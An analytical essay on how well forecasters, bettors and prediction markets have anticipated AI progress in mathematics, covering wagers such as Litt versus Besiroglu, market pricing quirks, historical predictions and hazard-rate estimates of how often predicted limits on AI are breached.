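Scored contests measure how far off people were, and in which direction, on questions that now have answers. They give much less information about calibration on rare events. The 2022 tournament had only four AI outcomes, which were closely related, and even fifty independent questions would leave room for error. Suppose one group's unlikely events happen 2.3% of the time and another's 8.6% of the time, matching the two forecasts for the Olympiad. If a judge took three or more events out of fifty as the sign of the higher rate, the judge would misclassify the first group about 11% of the time and the second about 18% of the time.

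Forecasts of distant events pose a different problem, because their scores arrive too late to help. Three years after the tournament, more than three-quarters of its questions were still open, and the next batch will not have answers until 2030. By then, the participants' views and the AI systems they were judging will be out of date.

Questions about research are also harder to score than questions about benchmarks. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, predicted in January 2026 that AI would not be able to publish a paper in a top mathematics journal that year. In the summer, after AI had proved dozens of specialised theorems, she decided that the prediction had clearly failed. When she checked it properly, she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed (Cotra, 2026, *Hurtling through 2026*). She had a strong record on benchmarks but still underestimated AI in research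 mathematics.

Theory building has no benchmark, so an organiser would need another way to decide the answer, such as naming a judge in advance. The 2022 tournament included a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. An organiser could similarly ask whether a named panel of mathematicians will credit an AI system with a major new theory by 2035. The forecasts could then be scored, although people would be predicting the panel's opinions as well as the progress of AI.

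## Bets and prediction markets

Unlike tournament participants, who answer the organisers' questions, people who bet choose their own question, agree on terms with an opponent and lose their stake if they are wrong. The stakes in bets about mathematics have been small, sometimes only reputation, but the odds still show roughly what each side believed. In a prediction market, many people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price can be read as a forecast.

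### A gold medal by 2025

In late 2021 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about whether AI would advance gradually or in sudden jumps. They looked for a nearer event they disagreed about and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano recorded their forecasts of whether an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 could win gold under the contest's time limits. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%.

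Christiano and Yudkowsky staked credibility instead of money. If we take their probabilities of a gold medal as exactly 8% for Christiano and 16% for Yudkowsky, someone who had trusted both men equally should become 67% confident in Yudkowsky after a medal. Without a medal, the same person should have become only 52% confident in Christiano, because the two men's probabilities of that outcome were close, at 92% and 84%.

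AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, at the last contest that counted. Yudkowsky won the comparison, although he had thought a medal unlikely, putting the chance at a little above 16%. The result is also weak evidence about sudden jumps, since someone who expected gradual progress could also have predicted a medal by 2025.

Christiano had also given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those contests. In 2025, the systems that won gold all failed problem 6, which is usually the hardest. They got full marks on the other five, which was exactly enough for the medal. In July 2026, several systems got perfect scores, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). If the deadline had been a year later, Christiano's 4% forecast would have looked as bad as the 8% one.

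### The offer against short timelines

In April 2022 the AI forecasters Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 against people who expected general AI within a few years. At even odds, they would win if no more than one of a list of milestones had happened by the start of 2026. They also offered a 3:1 version that ran to 2030. The two mathematical milestones were a score above 90% on the MATH benchmark without a calculator and an Olympiad gold medal. Others included a robot that could wash dishes and put them away at about human speed.

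One reader predicted that AI would reach neither mathematical milestone by 2030, but declined to bet money on it. AI had reached both by July 2025, which was enough for Barnett and Besiroglu to lose their bet. Barnett had already conceded in March 2023, before AI reached either milestone. Because mathematics alone could decide the bet, losing it was poor evidence that robots or general AI were close.

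### Litt against Besiroglu

By March 2025, Besiroglu had staked $250 that by 2030 AI could autonomously write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal. Daniel Litt staked $750 against him.

At these 3:1 odds, if p is the chance that AI succeeds, Litt expects to lose 750p dollars and to win 250(1 − p). The two amounts are equal when p = 250/(250 + 750), or 25%. The bet therefore made sense for Litt only if he put the chance below 25%, and for Besiroglu only if he put it above, but it does not show how far from 25% either estimate was. Be Giant quotes Litt as saying at the time that AI was "quite unlikely" to produce such a paper on its own, though quite likely to be involved in one.

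Besiroglu (2025) set out the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, on Manifold, where people trade with play money. The AI gets no detailed mathematical guidance and can use at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt is the judge. In the comments, he explained that the $100,000 was a rough estimate of the cost of having a top mathematician produce such a paper. The AI had to be able to produce such papers repeatedly, but he said an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably be enough on its own.

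The market price was 56% in December 2025 and 63% in April 2026. One trader put the chance below 10% because public models kept making serious mistakes on non-standard questions. The trader thought AI would need a completely different approach, perhaps "a complete integration with Lean", to write 25 pages of new derivations without an error. OpenAI and Levent Alpöge both published AI proofs in Lean that autumn.

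Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* quotes a February 2026 statement in which Litt said he expected to lose. He also thought he had been badly calibrated about existing models, more in the tone of his comments than in their content. He conceded in early August, days after OpenAI announced ten new results from its model Astra.

The bet is therefore over, more than three years early, but Litt conceded because he expected AI to meet the terms very soon, not because it had met them. No AI-generated paper had been accepted by the *Annals*. The Riemann proof of November would not have settled the matter either, because AI could not have found it without Alpöge's guidance, as Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*

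OpenAI's October release is a better candidate because people gave so little help with each problem. One of its manuscripts concerned the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). That is the kind of number theory the bet required, but Litt would still have had to judge the manuscript's quality, and OpenAI would have had to show that it cost less than $100,000 to produce.

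Litt told Be Giant that he had also been wrong about how AI would succeed. He had imagined that a system able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them. Instead, the models did high-quality work in "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do, and made up for lacking some human skills with superhuman ability in others.

A trader's argument for expecting enormous consequences is weaker if an AI can write only certain kinds of paper. The *Annals* publishes about 40 papers a year, so at $100,000 each an AI could match its output for $4 million. For $400 million it could produce a hundred times as much, which the trader thought would be worth more than a year of all human mathematics. But spending more would not produce the kinds of paper the AI cannot write.

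In July 2025, Litt opened a separate Manifold market on the broader question, *AI outperforms humans in all mathematical research areas by 2028?* (2025). It resolves "yes" if he believes in July 2028 that public AI tools outperform most professional mathematicians in every area of research, with very little human input. The price was 30% in August 2025.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra published two forecasts in each of five areas. She gave about an 80% chance that AI would manage the easier task by the end of the year, and about 20% for the harder one. She scored them on 13 August, with help from two AI models:

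| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science venue | Ambiguous, "beaten in spirit" |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player of a newer game after 50 hours of practice | Not done |
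| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make a game as good as an acclaimed one | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of festival standard | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |

Cotra concluded that mathematics was clearly well ahead of her predictions, while logistics and video were roughly on track. Across all the areas, she thought AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

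The table suggests her forecasts were better than that. If her probabilities were calibrated, we would expect about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones to be done by December. By mid-August, on a generous reading, AI had done three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones, so her probabilities may well turn out to be about right on average. Even the two mathematical results together would not be a great surprise, because her forecasts imply a 20% chance of both if a system that could write such a paper could certainly solve the Olympiad problem.

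The evidence that AI's progress in mathematics came early rests almost entirely on the research paper, because the Olympiad is held in July regardless of what AI can do. Readers objected that AI could not explain its results well enough to write the paper itself. Cotra had been thinking mainly about the mathematics rather than the writing, and AI had more than a dozen formally checked results by August.

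Cotra warns that she chose tasks that are easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. That is a reason not to apply her faster pace to theory building, which is hard to specify. In January, several people whose views she respects told her her forecasts were probably too optimistic.

### From yearly prices to a hazard rate

Anyone who thinks an event has more than a 29% chance should be willing to pay 0.29 for a contract that returns 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Traders with higher and lower estimates push the price up and down until it settles, ideally at a sensible average of their views.

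Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* has a separate contract for each year. The conjectures come from a Wikipedia list as it stood in August 2025. In April 2026 traders gave a 29% chance of a solution before 2027 and 42% before 2028. The hazard rate for 2027 is the chance of a first solution in that year, divided by the chance that there has been none before it: (0.42 − 0.29)/(1 − 0.29), or 18%. The same calculation works for later years:

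| By the end of | Price, April 2026 | Hazard rate for that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 29% | about 40% (see below) |
| 2027 | 42% | 18% |
| 2028 | 50% | 14% |
| 2029 | 53% | 6% |
| 2030 | 60% | 15% |
| 2031 | 68% | 20% |
| 2032 | 66% | −6% |

The first figure covers only the roughly eight months that were left in 2026. A 29% chance over eight months is equivalent to 1 − 0.71^(12/8), or about 40%, over a full year.

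Uncertainty could explain why the rate falls by more than half in 2027 even though AI was improving. If traders think the true chance is equally likely to be 60% or 5% a year, the hazard rate is 32.5% in the first year. If nothing happens that year, the lower figure becomes more believable, and the rate for the second year drops to 21%.

No such explanation works for the last row. Anything that happens before the end of 2031 also happens before the end of 2032, so the second price shouldn't be lower. A trader could have made a certain profit by buying the later contract at 66 and selling the earlier one at 68, but nobody had done so.

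By December 2026, AI had helped to settle three conjectures on the list. But the market requires that AI do more than 90% of the work and that most mathematicians accept the proof, and if a problem has several versions, the strongest one counts. Alpöge's guidance probably disqualifies the Riemann hypothesis. The Jacobian counterexample leaves the two-dimensional case undecided, so a judge could also dispute whether it counts. The Unique Games proof fits the rules best, and on a plain reading it should make the 2026 contract pay out.

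If solutions came independently at the rate implied by a price of 29%, the chance of three or more in eight months would be only about 0.5%. But these three were not independent, and only one clearly meets the rules.

### Contracts that miss the event

A prediction market's contract can differ widely from the question that people want answered, as one on the Riemann hypothesis shows. Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* had a price of 3% in April 2026, down from 5% in December 2025. The contract resolves "no" if anyone else publishes a valid proof first, as Alpöge of Anthropic did in November. The 3% forecast will therefore get an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0009, even though AI helped to prove the hypothesis that year.

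At least one trader was right about the contract for the wrong reason. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had suggested that AI would prove the hypothesis in two to five years. The trader put the chance that OpenAI would prove it within five years at less than one in a thousand. Another commenter called Brockman's remark "content-free nonsense".

A second contract, Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, did not depend on one company. In October 2025 its prices were 3% for a proof by AI alone, 8% for one by people and AI together, 3% for one by people alone and 86% for no proof. The collaboration happened 13 months later, but the rules also require peer review and publication in a prestigious journal, and in early December 2026 no complete written proof existed yet.

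The 86% is flawed for another reason. If nobody proves the hypothesis in time, the market resolves "N/A" and Manifold returns traders' stakes, so nobody could profit from correctly betting on "no proof". The other three prices should therefore have added up to 100%, because they matter only if a proof appears. They added up to 14%, so the traders had apparently ignored the rule.

Peer review also complicates Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which requires an AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem alone and have the proof published in a refereed journal. In June 2026 the median forecast was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* had a similar price of 31% in July 2025. The Manifold market also requires that people add no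 mathematical insight, which rules out Alpöge's proof. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution might qualify for both if a journal accepts it and OpenAI can show that the AI worked alone.

Other contracts depend on a prize being awarded. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* lists prices for a contract on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money. In June 2026 the prices were 3% for an award before 2027, 13% before 2028, 38% before 2030 and 58% before 2035. Only an announcement by the Clay Mathematics Institute counts. The rules also exclude counterexamples and disproofs, which could cause a dispute if someone proves that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down.

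These traders were careless even with real money at stake. The Clay institute waits two years after publication before awarding a prize, so an award before 2028 would have required a solution published by the end of 2025. No such solution existed in June 2026, and the 13% should have been close to zero. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the Riemann announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" but defends the unhurried process. By contrast, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Jacobian counterexample appeared on a Sunday afternoon in July and had been verified by the time the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning.

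### Few traders and little to gain

Awkward wording does not explain every forecasting error. In November 2025, Metaculus users' median forecast for when anyone would solve the Riemann hypothesis was December 2059. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that one week before the announcement forecasters still expected a solution in 2035. If he means the same question, the forecast had moved 24 years closer in a year and was still nine years too late. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that a dinner companion asked him the night before the announcement whether an AI proof was still several years away, and that he answered that one shouldn't be sure of such things any more.

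The Metaculus median for when AI will solve a Millennium problem alone moved later, even though mathematical AI improved quickly over the same period. A list beside Metaculus' *When will a computer program be listed as an author* shows a median of March 2034 in January 2025, June 2035 in November 2025 and December 2035 in June 2026. The movement may mean nothing, because there are only about 20 forecasters and a few people joining or leaving can shift the median by a year.

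The Manifold contracts were just as thinly traded. Twenty-four people had traded a total of 3,700 units of play money on the 129 conjectures, and Manifold gives every new user 1,000 units. Trading on the Riemann question for 2028 totaled 363 units. Real-money markets can be small too. Struct, a site that tracks markets, lists one on whether anyone would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2025. It had 228 traders and about $50,000 of trading, an average of about $60 per trade.

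The market on Litt's bet was far busier, with 293 traders and 510,000 units. Its April price of 63% was the most optimistic of the main forecasts here, and Litt conceded four months later. This is only one case, but it is consistent with more trading producing better prices.

Even a confident trader may have little reason to correct a wrong price, because a bet ties up the stake until the question resolves. At a price of 3%, someone certain that OpenAI would not be first to prove the Riemann hypothesis could pay 97 mana (Manifold's play money) to receive 100 at the end of the year, a gain of about 3%. The trader who put the chance below one in a hundred thousand for that year wrote that it was "just not worth parking mana here for that long". A price of 3% can therefore mean that traders think the chance is 3%, or that they think it is practically zero but have better uses for their mana.

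The problem is worse for markets with later deadlines, because money can be locked up for longer. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?* was priced at 50% in February 2026. A trader who believed the true chance was 70% could expect to turn 50 units into 70, but if the money stayed locked up for the full nine years, the return would be less than 4% a year.

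Manifold advertises that its forecasts are within 4 percentage points of the true probability on average. That average covers politics, sport and many other topics, and most of the questions concern events more common than proofs of famous conjectures. A four-point error is also larger than the whole forecast when the forecast is 3%, though it hardly matters at 50%.

Theory building also has a contract, Manifold's "Will AIs be widely recognized as having developed a new, innovative, foundational mathematical theory before 2030?" It requires testimonials from more than ten mathematicians at American and European universities, including two living Fields medallists, and the person who wrote the question decides the outcome. One commenter was fairly confident that AI would do this before 2032, then noticed that the question did not define "fundamental". A theory that AI publishes in 2029 could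 easily win recognition too late to count.

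## How often predicted limits have been breached

A trader pricing a contract on whether AI will produce a new mathematical theory could start from how often AI has done what people said it would not do. Nobody kept a full list of the sceptics' predictions, so the common assumption that nearly every predicted limit has been breached can't be fully checked. Optimists' predictions about AI have also failed often and publicly.

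### The theorem due by 1967

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". One of their three other predictions for the decade was that a computer would become world chess champion. They had some grounds for confidence, since they had already helped write a program that found proofs of theorems. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts from the talk, including a warning that successful programs of this kind were "still very few".

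No such theorem appeared by 1967. A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, forty years after the talk. One chess expert, quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, recalls laughing at the forecast because they knew "too much about chess", and was right about the deadline. Fortune (1958) more safely predicted that a computer might "someday" discover and prove a new theorem, which could never fail because it had no deadline.

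Whether and when Simon and Newell's prediction came true depends on what "discover" means. Decades after the talk, Colton concluded in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics* that no computer had both discovered and proved a theorem that mathematicians accepted as important. Computers had helped to prove important statements that people had already proposed. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used 1,200 hours of computing to prove that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. If "discover" means only finding the proof, OpenAI's model fulfilled the prediction 59 years late, when it disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. The prediction may still be unfulfilled if the computer must also think of the theorem.

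In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again. By then at least two of the four had missed their deadline by decades.

### Optimism and retreat

Muehlhauser (2016), in a review for Open Philanthropy, places the peak of optimism about AI between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as something they might see soon. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would start improving themselves explosively in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his estimate to about 1994, give or take ten years.

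Some famous examples of early hype are unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in several kinds of work, including some problem solving.

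There are fewer records of what the early sceptics thought. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that problems requiring judgment and insight were unusually difficult for computers and might need a different type of computer. Muehlhauser thinks it possible that most early AI researchers doubted that progress would be fast but had less reason than the optimists to say so in print. If so, the field was less optimistic than the published record suggests.

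The largest study of old forecasts is also about optimists. From a database of 257 predictions about AI, Armstrong and Sotala analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Experts made 62 of these, and their dates often differed by fifty years or more. About a third of the expert predictions (21) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 clustered in the same way. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise helped, and they blame a lack of feedback, since most forecasters never learn how wrong they were.

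Only 15 of the 95 predictions (16%) had failed by 2012, but the dates of the other 80 had not yet passed. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so all 15 predictions whose dates had passed were wrong, a failure rate of 100%. Neither percentage shows how many of the 95 will eventually fail. The sample may also be biased. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 forecasts in a related collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The people who compiled the collection had ties to the futurists and might have found quite different forecasts through other contacts.

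Optimists have repeatedly predicted AI progress too early. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, graded a sample of predictions about 2025 and found that most overestimated AI. One gave a 60% chance that a model in OpenAI's o-series would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. None did, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution nine months after the deadline. Taylor warns that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to be those who expect AI to be impressive.

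Other optimistic forecasts have not yet reached their deadlines. According to Math Scholar's *New AI stuns mathematicians with its problem-solving skill* (2025), an interviewer told Terence Tao in June 2024 that xAI co-founders Tony Wu and Christian Szegedy expected mathematics to be "solved" in two to three years. Szegedy had predicted in 2019 that a superhuman mathematician would emerge by 2029.

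### What the sceptics actually said

People often cite games as proof that sceptics are always wrong. In a 2024 interview with Epoch AI, the Fields medallist Richard Borcherds recalled strong chess players telling him, twenty or thirty years earlier, that computers would soon stop improving because they would never understand some things about chess. Computers kept improving, and Borcherds said he would not be surprised if the same happened in mathematics.

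A June 2026 essay in Boston Review describes a similar argument that circulates among mathematicians: "they" said AI could never solve Go, AI solved Go, mathematics is also a game, and so AI will solve mathematics. As the essay points out, what is true of one game need not be true of another, so the argument isn't a proof. Past experience still gives it some force, but how much depends on how many similar predictions have held, and people make the argument without naming anyone who was wrong about Go.

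Predictions about FrontierMath, which Epoch AI launched in November 2024, are better documented. Tao thought that the hardest problems would "resist AIs for several years at least". In the launch announcement, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), he said that without a real expert in the field, the only way to solve them in the near term would be to combine someone like a graduate student with a modern AI and algebra software. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, said that the questions he had looked at seemed harder than Olympiad problems and that he had no idea how to solve them, but he made no prediction about AI.

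A month later OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about a quarter of the benchmark. About a quarter of the problems were at Olympiad level, half needed graduate training and a quarter came from the frontier of research (Pillay, 2024, *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*). The o3 result therefore did not refute Tao, who was talking about the hardest problems. But his limit had been breached by June 2026, after about nineteen months, when the best models scored about 87% on the original difficulty levels and 88% on a harder one (Digital Applied, 2026). If the mix of problems had stayed the same, a score of 87% would require solving at least 12 of every 25 research-level problems, even with a perfect score on all the others.

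In July 2025, after AI reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, Daniel Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "clearly on the horizon" and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Alpöge and Claude had a proof sixteen months later. But Litt was denying that a medal made such a proof a clear prospect. He noted that Olympiad contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed obstacles such as long-term planning and a lack of training data, but said it was possible that "some or all of these will be solved soon". He gave neither a date nor a probability, so the proof didn't refute him, although it came sooner than most readers would have guessed.

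### Why famous failures are not a base rate

A failure rate cannot be calculated from these cases, partly because people are more likely to remember predictions that failed. A sceptic's remark becomes a good story once a machine has proved it wrong, but a correct remark looks obvious and few people repeat it. In *predictions past and future*, Lipton (2011) recalls one of his own correct predictions in theoretical computer science, that nobody would prove during 2010 that a famous logic problem needs circuits above a certain modest size. When he graded the forecast, he called it an easy one. Lipton also served on committees that wrote ten-year research plans, and he often asked to see the plan from a decade earlier but never got one.

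Predictions of "never" introduce a different bias because they can only be settled by being proved wrong. Suppose twenty people said "never", and AI has since proved eight of them wrong. Someone who counts only the settled predictions will find that AI breached eight out of eight.

People also reinterpret vague predictions after the event, as Simon did with his own. Even a fairly precise forecast can be judged in two ways. Litt expected public models to produce two or three clearly correct solutions in the first round of First Proof. Scientific American reported that the results matched what he and others had expected. In a later Scientific American article, *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, he said that AI had performed better than he expected. By then the count included attempts by the AI companies, and AI appeared to have at least partly solved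 as many as eight of the ten problems.

### Counting claim-years

The breach rate for predicted limits can be calculated the way medical researchers calculate a death rate when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They divide the number of deaths by the total time patients were at risk. For predicted limits, the rate is the number of breaches divided by the total years at risk. A limit's time at risk runs from the day someone stated it until AI breached it, its deadline passed, or the count ended, whichever came first. Limits not breached in that time, called censored cases, add years but no breaches.

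Take twenty hypothetical limits. AI breached eight of them after an average of a year and a half, which makes 12 claim-years. The other twelve have stood for an average of two years and four months, which adds 28. Eight breaches in 40 claim-years give a hazard rate of 0.2 a year. If the rate stays constant, the chance that a limit survives t years is e^(−0.2t), so about 55% survive three years. (A rate of 0.2 a year means an 18% chance of a breach within one year, slightly under 20%, because a limit that falls in March cannot fall again in June.)

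If five of the eight breached limits were on the list only because the breach made them famous, and they accounted for 10 of the claim-years, removing them would leave three breaches in 30 claim-years. At that rate of 0.1 per claim-year, about 74% of limits would survive three years. A list would avoid this bias if it included only limits that someone could have found before the outcome, for example in a register of bets.

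The rate is also uncertain because it is based on only eight breaches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.39 a year, so the proportion of predicted limits surviving three years could be anywhere from 31% to 77%, even if the list had no bias.

A single old claim can also account for most of the claim-years. Adding Lucas's 1961 claim that minds are not machines to the original twenty contributes 65 claim-years and no breach, which cuts the rate from 0.2 to 0.08. For most of those years computers could do very little mathematics, so his claim was hardly at risk. Combining different periods can also understate the recent rate, though by less. If one of the eight breaches came in the first 20 claim-years and seven in the latest 20, the recent rate is 0.35, and only 35% of limits would survive another three years at that rate.

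### Eight dated limits

Nobody appears to have published a systematic dataset of predictions about what AI would not do in mathematics. Armstrong and Sotala left the study of impossibility claims for later work. A small table can still show how the calculation works on real cases.

This section counts a prediction if a named person publicly said, in 2022 or later, that AI would not do a particular mathematical thing within a stated period, or put the chance at 25% or less. That excludes Litt's comment on the Riemann hypothesis, which gave no period, and the chess players, who are unnamed. Tao's "several years at least" counts as three years. Epoch AI's 2024 interviews add two more limits. Tao did not expect AI to do mathematical research unassisted within three to four years. Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake humans at research in about ten years, but "not in the next year".

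| Who, when | Predicted limit | Status, December 2026 | Claim-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2022 | No Olympiad gold by 2025 (chance below 8%) | Breached July 2025 | 3.4 |
| Christiano, 2022 | Hardest Olympiad problem unsolved to 2025 (4% chance of a solution) | Held to its deadline | 3.4 |
| Borcherds, 2024 | AI won't overtake humans at research within a year | Held to its deadline | 1.0 |
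| Tao, 2024 | No unassisted research within three to four years | Disputed | 2.0 |
| Tao, 2024 | Hardest FrontierMath problems resist for several years | Breached by June 2026 | 1.6 |
| Litt, 2025 | No *Annals*-quality papers by AI alone by 2030 (chance below 25%) | Disputed; he conceded early | 1.7 |
| Litt, 2026 | No Millennium problem solved by AI alone within ten years | Disputed | 0.8 |
| Cotra, 2026 | No paper fit for a top venue in 2026 (20% chance of one) | Disputed | 0.9 |

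A strict judge would count two breaches in about 15 claim-years, or 0.13 a year. At that rate, 67% of limits would survive three years. A generous judge would also count the four disputed cases. OpenAI's October results came from single prompts, which looks like unassisted research, and its Navier–Stokes solution may have needed no human ideas. That makes six breaches in about 14 claim-years, or 0.43 a year, and 28% of limits would survive three years. The generous count has slightly fewer claim-years because a limit stops adding them once AI breaches it.

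So the answer depends mostly on four judgements about wording. These judgements are related, because all four disputed cases depend on what AI did in research mathematics during 2026. A mathematician who thinks research includes choosing the question will reject Tao's case and may hesitate to accept some of the others.

The two limits that held are easy to forget, or even misremember as breached, because AI solved the hardest Olympiad problem only a year after Christiano's deadline. Leaving out these two limits raises the strict rate from 0.13 to 0.19 a year and lowers the proportion of limits surviving three years from 67% to 56%.

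The inclusion rule cannot remove every bias. All eight limits come from well-known people whose bets, interviews and blog posts attracted attention, partly because AI has since done well. A fair search would cover every interview with a mathematician from, say, 2022 to 2025, recording each dated claim before checking its outcome, and would probably find many unremarkable predictions that held.

### Lists fixed in advance

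Some forecasters do write down their predictions beforehand and publish every result. Each edition of the State of AI Report (2026) ends with predictions for the next twelve months, which its writers grade a year later without changing the wording. Of 69 graded forecasts, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. Most of the wrong ones got the direction right but the timing wrong. For example, the 2018 forecast that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war failed in 2019, but chips were central to American export controls by 2022. The 48% success rate isn't a base rate for limits, because the writers grade themselves and most of their forecasts say that something will happen rather than that it won't.

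A published list of open problems also avoids the bias of memory, because nobody chose the problems after seeing which ones AI would solve. On the Wikipedia list behind Manifold's market, AI helped to settle three of the 129 conjectures between August 2025 and early December 2026. That is three in about 170 conjecture-years, or 0.018 per conjecture per year, roughly a seventh of the strict rate for the eight predicted limits. All three results came between July and November 2026. Counting only from July would triple the rate, but choosing that window after seeing the results again selects the memorable cases.

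Paul Erdős's problems were solved faster. The mathematician Thomas Bloom had catalogued nearly 1,000 of them on his website by August 2025, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). During the previous twenty months, 111 had changed from "open" to "solved", between five and six a month, although in some cases people had only rediscovered an old proof. Dahlgren (2026), in *AI for mathematics*, puts the number solved with the help of AI at around 50 by late March 2026. If all of these came after August 2025, AI-assisted solutions alone were arriving at about seven a month, slightly faster than the earlier rate from all sources.

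| Reference class | Breaches or solutions | Years at risk | Rate per year | Survive three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight predicted limits, strict judge | 2 | 15 | 0.13 | 67% |
| Eight predicted limits, generous judge | 6 | 14 | 0.43 | 28% |
| 129 conjectures on Wikipedia | 3 | 170 | 0.018 | 95% |
| Erdős problems | about 50 | about 580 | 0.09 | 77% |

The Erdős rate is probably too low because the catalogue of 1,000 includes problems that people had solved long before. Bloom also kept adding problems, so his list was not completely fixed.

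The rates differ because people argue about whether AI will do something when it seems nearly within reach, so predicted limits tend to lie close to what AI can already do. A list of famous conjectures, by contrast, includes many that nobody knows how to attack. The Erdős problems range from famous questions to obscure ones that few people had tried. A forecaster using these figures has to judge whether a new limit is more like a bet between experts or more like an item on Wikipedia's list.

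Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a set of unsolved problems that mathematicians have sorted by significance. Epoch AI added them to its benchmark in February 2026, and by late March AI had solved one, about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. As results accumulate, the set should show how often AI solves problems at each level of significance. It cannot show how often AI builds theories, because it contains only questions that people have already posed.

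### When nothing has been breached

For theory building, a strict judge would count no breaches, but the hazard rate could still be above zero. If the rate is h, the chance of seeing no breach in T claim-years is e^(−hT). This chance falls to 5% when h is about 3/T, so having no breaches would be quite surprising if the rate were any higher.

Suppose ten people had each stated a clear limit on theory building a year ago, and all ten limits still stood. After those ten claim-years without a breach, a breach rate as high as 0.3 per limit per year would still be plausible. At that rate, about 41% of the limits would survive another three years. Lowering the upper bound to 0.05 would take 60 claim-years without a breach. These figures assume the limits are independent, but one new model that could build theories might breach all of them at once.

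## Extrapolating from benchmarks and past milestones

Counting the limits that AI has breached treats all the remaining ones alike, whether AI is close to breaching them or has made no progress. Benchmark scores measure how close AI is, and forecasters can extrapolate from a series of scores. Their projections depend heavily on where the series starts and on whether the test stays the same. Forecasters can't use this method for a task on which every system scores zero, because the scores show no trend.

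### FrontierMath's tiers and scores

Mathematicians write the problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, and Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for an advanced graduate student, while Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A model can run programs while it works, then submits short code that returns its answer, which a computer marks right or wrong. Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, recalls helping to write Tier 4, where each answer had to be an exact number of about twenty digits or more. That rule makes lucky guesses nearly impossible and means Epoch AI doesn't have to check proofs.

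| When | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2% | not yet written | original |
| December 2024 (o3, OpenAI's own test) | about 24% | not yet written | original |
| October 2025 (GPT-5 Pro) | – | 13% | original |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% | – | original |
| Early 2026 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | – | 31% | original |
| First half of 2026 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 50% | 38% | original |
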